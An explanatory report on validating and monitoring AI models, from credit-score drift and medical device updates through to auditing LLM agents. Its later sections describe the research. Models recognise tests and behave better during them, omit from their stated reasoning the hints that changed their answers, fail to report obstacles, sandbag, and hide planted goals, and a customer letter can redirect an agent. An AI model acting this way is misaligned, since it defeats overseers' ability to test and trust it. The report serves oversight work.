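PSI = Σ (*oᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*oᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the expected share in band *i* and *oᵢ* is the observed share.

| Score band | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
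|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.063** |

The usual alarm threshold is 0.1, so the bank's dashboard would show no problem even though the high-risk band has grown by half. If 10,000 people apply each month and the bank refuses everyone in that band, it now refuses 3,000 a month instead of 2,000.

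A fixed alarm level also does not account for the number of cases. Chance alone would produce an index this high roughly one time in five with 50 applicants, but it is not a believable explanation with 10,000. The bank should therefore set a separate limit for any band that triggers a decision, for example by investigating if the high-risk share passes 25%.

The index can miss a rise in defaults, which is a more serious problem. If a recession doubled the default rate in every band while the applicants' data stayed the same, the index would be zero. To notice this sooner, the bank could compare its predictions with an early sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months. The Federal Reserve expects monitoring to take account of changes in products, clients and market conditions as well as in the data. For example, the bank's staff may hear about a factory closure months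 before it affects any statistic.

The hospital learns patients' outcomes within a day, but the model's warnings can change those outcomes. If a nurse responds to a warning and prevents the crisis, the records show a warning with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. The sepsis model could instead look more accurate than it is, because the 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely, but they note that the problem has no standard solution. The hospital should at least track total deaths on its wards, since a warning may prevent a death but cannot change how the records classify one.

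### When the reasons change but the accuracy does not

Suppose the bank opens branches in three new cities. At approval, missed payments accounted for 40% of the total SHAP credit across all applicants, and postcode for 5%. Six months later the figures are 28% and 17%, with the other inputs' shares unchanged. The accuracy report shows no problem because the early repayment results are as good as before. But the reviewer approved a model that relied largely on applicants' payment history and hardly at all on where they lived, and that no longer describes how the bank makes its decisions.

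The bank can track this in two ways:

1. **Explain a random sample of new cases each month.** Record each input's average share, overall and for important groups such as refused applicants. Keep the method's settings and baseline the same, because a new baseline can move the shares by itself.
2. **Explain a fixed set of old cases as well.** Two hundred would do. If the model and the settings have not changed, these explanations should not change either, apart from any sampling noise.

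If both sets of explanations shift, someone has probably changed the model, the software or the settings. If only the new cases shift, the cause is the applicants or their data, as with the new branches.

The stability index formula can summarise the shift, and it gives 0.19 for the shares above. But the 0.1 alarm was meant for score bands and has no special meaning here. The bank would do better to measure how much the shares vary in its first few months and investigate anything well outside that range. It should also repeat the removal test on recent cases, since an explanation method that was faithful for the old applicants may not be for the new ones.

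Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, describes a fraud-detection model that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors asked why it had refused a particular transaction, and 23% of its decisions scored below the minimum for explanation quality, as did 62% of those in the highest-risk category. The score combined how much of a prediction the main inputs accounted for, whether SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs alike, and whether similar decisions kept similar explanations over time.

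Breaking the results down by risk is a good idea, because the worst group was not visible in the overall figure. But the case is weak evidence. Pathak reports that the share of poorly explained decisions rose by 0.8 percentage points a week over the year and ended at 23%, which is impossible because that rise would total about 42 points. Also, none of the three measures tests whether the explanations are faithful.

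### Changing an approved model

An organisation should review a model again when the intended use, the inputs, the model itself or the operator's role changes in a way that could invalidate the approval evidence. The new branches would require another review if the file had covered only the old cities, even though nobody changed the code. The Federal Reserve similarly advises banks to do more analysis before they extend a model beyond its original purpose.

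According to the Congressional Research Service, changes to a medical device after approval generally require another application in the United States. In a recent example relevant to the melanoma company, the FDA moved certain aids for assessing possible skin cancer into its moderate-risk class in April 2026 to speed up access. According to PRIA's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*, their makers must still apply again if they change the algorithm beyond a legal threshold. Roughly, a change crosses that threshold if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use.

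This suits a device that rarely changes, but a company that wants to retrain its model every year would have to keep applying. Congress therefore authorised **predetermined change control plans** in 2022. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA agrees, it can make them later without applying again. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists the three parts of a plan under the FDA's August 2025 guidance. For the melanoma software they might read:

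- **Description of modifications.** The company will retrain the model once a year and add photographs from new phone cameras.
- **Modification protocol.** Each new version must find at least 90% of melanomas in fresh test photographs, and do no worse than the current version for any skin tone or camera.
- **Impact assessment.** New cameras will let more clinics use the software, but could introduce colour differences that look like disease. Separate results for each camera will show this.

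A plan does not allow the model to learn on its own, take on a new intended use or be replaced by an unrelated model. For example, the company could not use this plan to have the model start assessing rashes.

One plan already in use covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out, on patients whose data the developers had not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups. A plan needs both kinds of test. If updates only had to meet the original targets, a model that had improved well beyond them could get worse with each update and still pass.

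The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined and documented the change in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not say how detailed the description of the change must be, and that EU device law has no direct equivalent. A company that sells in both markets could start from its FDA plan, but it should ask its notified body early whether the plan is specific enough.

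Few makers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. The second study covers one year and a smaller set of devices, which may explain part of the difference. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why so few devices have plans.

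Buyers should also ask how they will learn about a change. Only 74% of the plans reported how the maker would notify users. In 70% of those, the maker would use the labelling or instructions, and in 30% it would write to users directly. A hospital that never rereads the instructions could use a retrained model for months while relying on test results from the old one. The hospital's contract should require direct notice before each update.

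### What recalls reveal

In the United States, a recall may mean that the maker removes a device or corrects it, for example with a software update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that took the 510(k) route. At the end of the study, 59% of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. These findings are a strong argument for checking earlier when a device would be hard to withdraw.

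Better evidence before approval might prevent some recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

This threefold difference probably overstates the benefit of a study. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study (plausible range 1.2–12.7%) and a 4.9% chance without one (1.6–16.8%). These ranges largely overlap.

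Their data also show why checks have to continue after approval. Safety reports for 12 of the 43 recalled devices described problems with how people used the device, including uses the maker had not expected. This was the most common named type of problem. A study before approval may not reveal what users will do a year later.

A low rate of device recalls does not prove that the devices that were not recalled work well. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. If a model slowly went from catching 80% of cancers to catching 65%, no single missed cancer would reveal the decline.

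### Stricter checks first, or faster approval with more monitoring?

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale. A company would qualify if it already had clearance for a related product, but it would have to monitor the new product, train users and publish information about the product. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026.

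Review before use delays good products as well as bad ones. The median FDA review takes 162 days for AI devices meant for children and 134 days for other AI devices, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026), and preparing the application takes further time. Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company blames regulation for the low figure, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so a lack of cleared products can hardly be the whole explanation.

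The cost of delay is still real. Suppose a good tool prevents 300 missed cancers a year. A 134-day review then costs about 110 missed cancers. Of every ten new tools, suppose nine are good and one has a fault that would cause 1,200 extra missed cancers a year, and review catches such faults half the time:

- Reviewing all ten tools delays the nine good ones, at a cost of about 990 missed cancers.
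- Without review, the faulty tool does harm until monitoring finds it and someone withdraws it. Review prevents half of that harm on average, or 600 missed cancers for each year the tool would have stayed in use.

With these invented numbers, review is worth the delay if monitoring would take more than about 20 months to remove a faulty tool. If two tools in ten were faulty, that threshold would fall to about nine months. So whether review is worth the delay depends heavily on how common serious faults are and how quickly monitoring finds them.

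On the first point, the FDA had evidence from its own files. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of radiology software, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants already had clearance for a similar product. The holds undermine the idea that one clearance shows a company can judge its next product alone, though they don't mean the products were dangerous, since the fault may lie in how the companies tested them. RSNA, the radiologists' society, added that the exemption would have covered entirely new products, including ones built on novel designs or data, not just small improvements.

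The petitioner also argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse, but the FDA disagreed. When software marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy. A false alarm may therefore lead to an unnecessary procedure, and a missed cancer may stay hidden until the patient falls ill. Under the agency's test for exemptions, such software needs review before use.

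The record of follow-up studies is another reason not to rely on monitoring. The first large outside study of Epic's second sepsis model across several health systems appeared more than three years after the model went on the market, and it did not measure whether the model saved lives. Among recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days (about 15 months), which excludes faults that nobody noticed. National monitoring is only beginning. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to track how AI devices perform in practice, and in November it was still looking for hospitals to help design the method.

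No application, however strictly reviewed, can show how a model will perform after a hospital changes its equipment or its staff grow used to the alerts. Faster approval can make sense for tools whose errors are mild and quickly visible, such as software that takes a bone measurement the radiologist can repeat. For other tools, regulators could attach conditions to the approval. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends that early access come with staged introduction, monitoring for drift and for subgroups in which the model performs poorly, and rules fixed in advance for stopping or returning to an older version. A regulator could also have the approval expire on a set date unless the maker delivers results from hospitals it did not choose, which would give the maker a reason to finish the follow-up study on time.

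## General-purpose models and agents

The mortgage model, the deterioration model and the vial camera each do one job. A large language model can draft a letter, summarise a contract, write software and answer medical questions, because its developers trained it on vast amounts of text rather than on the records of one task. An agent is a system in which such a model also chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or moving money.

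Suppose the imaginary bank wants an agent to deal with customers who cannot pay their mortgages. The agent would read a customer's letter, look up the account, consult the bank's policy, and then draft a reply for a member of staff or grant a payment holiday itself. The bank would rent the underlying model from a developer, which would run it on the developer's own computers.

### What makes them harder to approve

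The bank can write a statement of intended use for its agent, but the statement has to be narrow because the developer did not build the model for that use and the model will also respond to requests outside it. Drapeau compares summarising past investigations that might be relevant to a problem in a medicine factory with determining the problem's cause. A company could use the same model and records for both tasks, but determining the cause needs far more evidence. Similarly, the bank could more easily justify an agent that finds the policy clauses relevant to a letter than one that decides who deserves a payment holiday.

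A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same letter can get different answers. If the agent wrongly grants a holiday in 5% of its attempts at one letter, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the fault. As with the cracked vials, reviewers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Errors can also accumulate over a long task. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, an agent that takes 20 steps and gets each right 99% of the time will complete about 82% of its cases without an error.

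Drapeau thinks the main difficulty in approving language models is that they combine variable outputs with training data the buyer cannot inspect, unreliable signs of confidence, and changes that the vendor controls. Variable outputs alone would not prevent approval. He points out that medicine manufacturers already validate biological tests whose results vary.

The agent's behaviour also depends on the bank's written instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. Changing one sentence of the instructions could change its decisions even though the model stays the same. A sentence in the customer's letter that looks like an instruction might also redirect the agent, because the model reads both the letter and the bank's instructions as text. The bank therefore has to approve a particular combination of model version, instructions, documents, tools and permissions.

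Nobody can briefly describe what a large language model computes. A reviewer can read an additive model's curves in an afternoon, but a language model contains billions of numbers, and each word it writes can depend on everything before it. Feature attribution could rank the words in a customer's letter by their influence on one output, but it would not explain why, ten steps earlier, an agent looked up one account record and ignored another.

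### How the sector rules respond

The Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, their April guidance on model risk, because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises them for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. The request for information that the OCC and the other regulators planned in April does not seem to have appeared by early December.

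The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, so the term also covers ordinary chatbots. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. In it, the OCC suggests that banks could classify risk by the potential consequences, how much authority the bank hands over, and the degree of human oversight. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

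This is a sensible way to decide how strict to be, and the bank can apply it without understanding the model. By this standard, the agent that grants payment holidays needs stronger controls than the one that drafts replies, even if both use the same model. But the bank still has to decide what evidence would show that the agent is good enough. The framework covers testing, documentation and independent challenge, but the OCC presents these components as illustrative considerations for examiners and expects to update them regularly. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

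European medicine regulators took a stricter position. Their July 2025 draft of Annex 22 bars generative AI from critical manufacturing tasks. A factory could use a language model to summarise old records, provided qualified staff checked the result, but not to decide whether a batch is safe to sell. Drapeau argues that four of the draft's controls would be difficult to apply to language models even without the ban:

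- **Separate test data.** A manufacturer cannot show that the model has never seen its test cases if it does not know what the developer trained the model on.
- **Explanations.** When someone asks a language model for its reasons, it produces more text, which may not describe the computation behind its answer.
- **Confidence scores.** A model can give a high probability to a sentence that is false.
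- **Control of changes.** The developer may alter a model that it hosts without the manufacturer noticing.

EMA has been reconsidering the ban since the public consultation showed support for allowing these models. At its summer workshop, it asked experts what evidence would show that guardrails (controls that block or catch bad outputs) are reliable, and how they could stay effective when the model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. In November the annex was still a draft and the ban was still the published position, so a manufacturer should check for a final text before planning a critical use.

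If EMA relaxes the ban, human review will probably matter more. According to Pharmaceutical Online, when a manufacturer relies on a person's final decision to justify lighter testing, the draft may require that person to check every output and keep records of the checks. Drapeau suggests approving reviewers for one system, version and task at a time, and testing whether they can spot a made-up reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The test is similar to the planted-fault tests for model reviewers, and the bank could use it for the staff who check the agent's draft replies.

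### What reviewers can examine instead

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural tests** | How often the system fails on cases like those in the test | How it behaves when it does not recognise a test, or in situations nobody tried |
| **The developer's system card** | What the developer tested and which weaknesses it found | How the model behaves with the bank's instructions and tools |
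| **The model's stated reasoning** | Possible reasons for an output, which someone can then test | That these reasons produced the output |
| **Inspection of internals** | That a particular internal pattern affects behaviour | That no other pattern would cause harm |

**Behavioural tests** are the most useful of these for the bank because it can run them on its complete system. It would collect old letters, including some with missing documents or misleading statements, run the agent on each one many times, and compare its decisions with those of experienced staff. It should also check each step the agent took, since the agent could open the wrong customer's account and still reach the right decision.

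These tests rely on the model behaving the same way in use, which is becoming harder to assume. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported more signs than before that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, detected that it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The bank can reduce this problem by making its tests look like ordinary work and running a silent trial on real letters, but it cannot rule out that the model still detects a difference.

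**System cards** are reports that developers publish with new models, covering abilities, safety tests and known problems. They can help a reviewer decide what to test. For example, OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A bank considering either model should remove a payslip from some test cases and check whether the agent reports it missing. But the developer, which sells the model, chooses the tests and writes the card. The card also describes the model before the bank adds its own instructions and tools, so good results in it cannot replace the bank's tests.

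**Stated reasoning**, the text many models write before they answer, can omit something that changed the answer, even when it looks like the explanation a reviewer wants. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions and looking at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

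A reviewer can still use an agent's stated reasoning to form hypotheses. If the agent writes that it refused a payment holiday because a payslip was missing, the bank can add the payslip and run the case again. If the agent still refuses, the missing payslip was probably not the whole reason.

A model's opinion of an action is also a poor guide to whether it will take that action. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined a model that had acted harmfully during a test. The model often called the act harmful when the institute asked about it separately, but did it anyway when the situation came up again. Newer models behaved this way less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. The bank's reviewer should therefore judge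 the agent by what it does with its tools, and give little weight to what it says it would do.

**Inspecting the internals** means studying the numbers a model computes as it runs. One common method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers down into thousands or millions of features, some of which respond to a recognisable idea such as chocolate or flattery. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model behaves worse when a feature for "this is a test" is suppressed, that is much better evidence that recognising a test affects its behaviour than the model's own account. Anthropic did something like this when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and found that the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases.

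*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) recommends two checks on any such finding. Changing the identified component should have the predicted effect, and the change should not affect unrelated behaviour. If suppressing a supposed "test" feature also ruins the model's arithmetic, the feature probably does more than its label suggests. The paper also notes that most of these methods require direct access to the model's internals, which developers of the most powerful models usually do not give to outsiders. The bank could not inspect the model it rents, but it could ask what the developer had found in its own inspections.

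### Searching for a planted goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Anthropic researchers of how well auditors can find a goal that a model hides. The test works like the planted-fault test for reviewers, but the fault is a goal instead of a shortcut in the data.

The goal was to please reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers planted it in stages:

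1. They trained a language model on invented documents about reward models. According to these documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to act on most of these preferences, so that it really did add chocolate to unsuitable recipes.
3. They trained it not to reveal the goal when someone asked.

The model then also acted on preferences it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

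Four teams had three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three teams had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

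This is good evidence that a hidden goal can be found and that access helps, but it shows little about how often an audit would succeed. By the formula for clean cases, three successes in three attempts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. The teams had also been warned, and a warning helped reviewers in the earlier experiments with planted shortcuts. Searching the training data worked partly because the researchers had put documents about the goal there, and there might be no such documents for a goal that arises by accident.

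*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models were trained to deny. An AI agent audited them with various sets of tools. It did best with tools that needed no access to the models' internals, especially ones that used another model to generate many different prompts. Tools for inspecting internals sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well in isolation did not help the agent much. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, so the 2025 experiment may have used an easier kind of model to audit.

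These results are encouraging for outsiders like the bank, because they suggest that the fourth team's failure was not inevitable. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), however, auditors could not reliably identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Further training on a single correct example did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which could lead to false accusations. This method also requires retraining the model, which a customer may not be able to do.

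### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

A regulator would like to know that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms. An auditor can show this only with a method that would have found any such mechanism, whereas finding a single one is enough to show that the model contains one.

Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden goal and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 75% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 1% to about 0.25%. If it finds only 20%, the chance falls to about 0.8%. Experiments with planted goals can measure the detection rate for goals of that kind, but nobody knows the rate for goals that developers did not plant and have not thought of.

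Testing a model from the outside cannot rule out misbehavior, because the model might misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, far too many to test.

Reviewers could in principle get around this by inspecting the model's internals to find the mechanism without knowing the phrase that triggers it. But Orgad and colleagues conclude that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for models whose internals anyone can download. A regulator with full access would therefore still lack a reliable method.

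Orgad and colleagues give several reasons why research on explaining models has not produced more usable results. Many studies use small models or look at how a model predicts a single word, while real systems write long texts and take many steps. Researchers often compare a new method only with similar methods, although simpler techniques such as changing the instructions may work better. The findings can also be hard to use. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and learns little from hearing that layers 7 and 9 of a network interact. Auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system, and Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge methods partly by whether they make system-wide audits feasible.

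For now, the bank is better off limiting what a hidden fault could do. It can route the agent's actions through ordinary software that allows only payment holidays of up to three months, and only for customers who have not had one in the past two years. A reviewer can read these rules, and the agent cannot change them. This prevents the agent from cancelling a mortgage, though it may still choose the wrong customers for a payment holiday.

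### Proving that a system stays within limits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious version of this idea, in which a mathematical proof would replace much of the review of the AI model. People would review a model of the environment in which the AI acts and a specification of what counts as safe. A machine would then check a proof that the AI's actions satisfy the specification in that environment, so nobody would have to understand how the AI chooses its actions.

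For example, suppose a hospital wants an AI to set the dose of a drug every hour. The model of the environment could be a simple equation:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *k* × *c*ₜ + *d*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the amount of the drug in the patient's blood, *k* is the share that remains after an hour, and *d*ₜ is the new dose. Doctors believe that *k* is never above 0.9, and the specification is that *c* must never exceed 10 units. If separate software limits each dose to 1 unit, then a patient who starts at or below 10 units can have at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 an hour later. The same holds for every later hour, so *c* never exceeds the limit, whatever the AI does.

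The main objection is that the proof holds only if the model of the environment is accurate. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys has a *k* of 0.95. With a dose of 1 unit every hour, the amount in the blood would climb towards 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 units, twice the limit. The proof does not apply to this patient, even though it contains no error. Andrew Dickson made the general argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubting that anyone could model the physical world in enough detail to get strong guarantees about what an AI does in it.

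Supporters can reply that the model of the environment can allow for uncertainty, and that the system can switch to a safe fallback when measurements stop matching the model. This works reasonably well for the drug, because the hospital can measure its level in the blood. It would be much harder for the bank's agent, because someone would have to write down how customers respond to letters and what counts as treating them fairly, and reviewers would have to agree that the description was complete.

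The approach is still at the research stage. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme based on it, initially directed by Dalrymple. Since 2024, AI has become much better at producing proofs that computers can check, so the proof is now less of an obstacle, but this does not help a reviewer judge whether 0.9 is the right limit for *k*. No regulator appears to have approved a general-purpose agent on the basis of such a proof, though narrow systems with measurable limits seem a realistic place to start.

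### Access before release

Much of the best evidence about a general-purpose model is available only to its developer, and hundreds of banks and hospitals cannot each audit the same model. Governments have therefore started to seek access themselves, preferably before the model is released.

In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable of these models. A developer that signs this chapter must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It must also give independent evaluators access to the model, with some exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones.

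The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its use and impose fines. The AI Act also requires developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. The bank should ask for this information before it writes its own file.

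The United States has a less formal arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing requirement in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI later limited a release at the government's request.

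Thirty days is ten times as long as the teams in Anthropic's experiment had, but government testers have to look for many kinds of danger rather than one planted goal. In early November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose details of the testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A bank therefore cannot treat a model's release as evidence that it passed any particular test.

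Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

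Evaluators inside a company could have the same kind of access as the three successful teams, and the wait would give them more time to use it. They still could not show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, so the government would have to decide how much doubt to accept before it blocked anything.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, as had Elon Musk. But Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The risk is real, because the largest developers can most easily afford the tests and know most about designing them. Limiting the duties to the most powerful models would spare smaller rivals much of the cost,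 and letting people with no stake in the developers choose the tests would address more of his objection.
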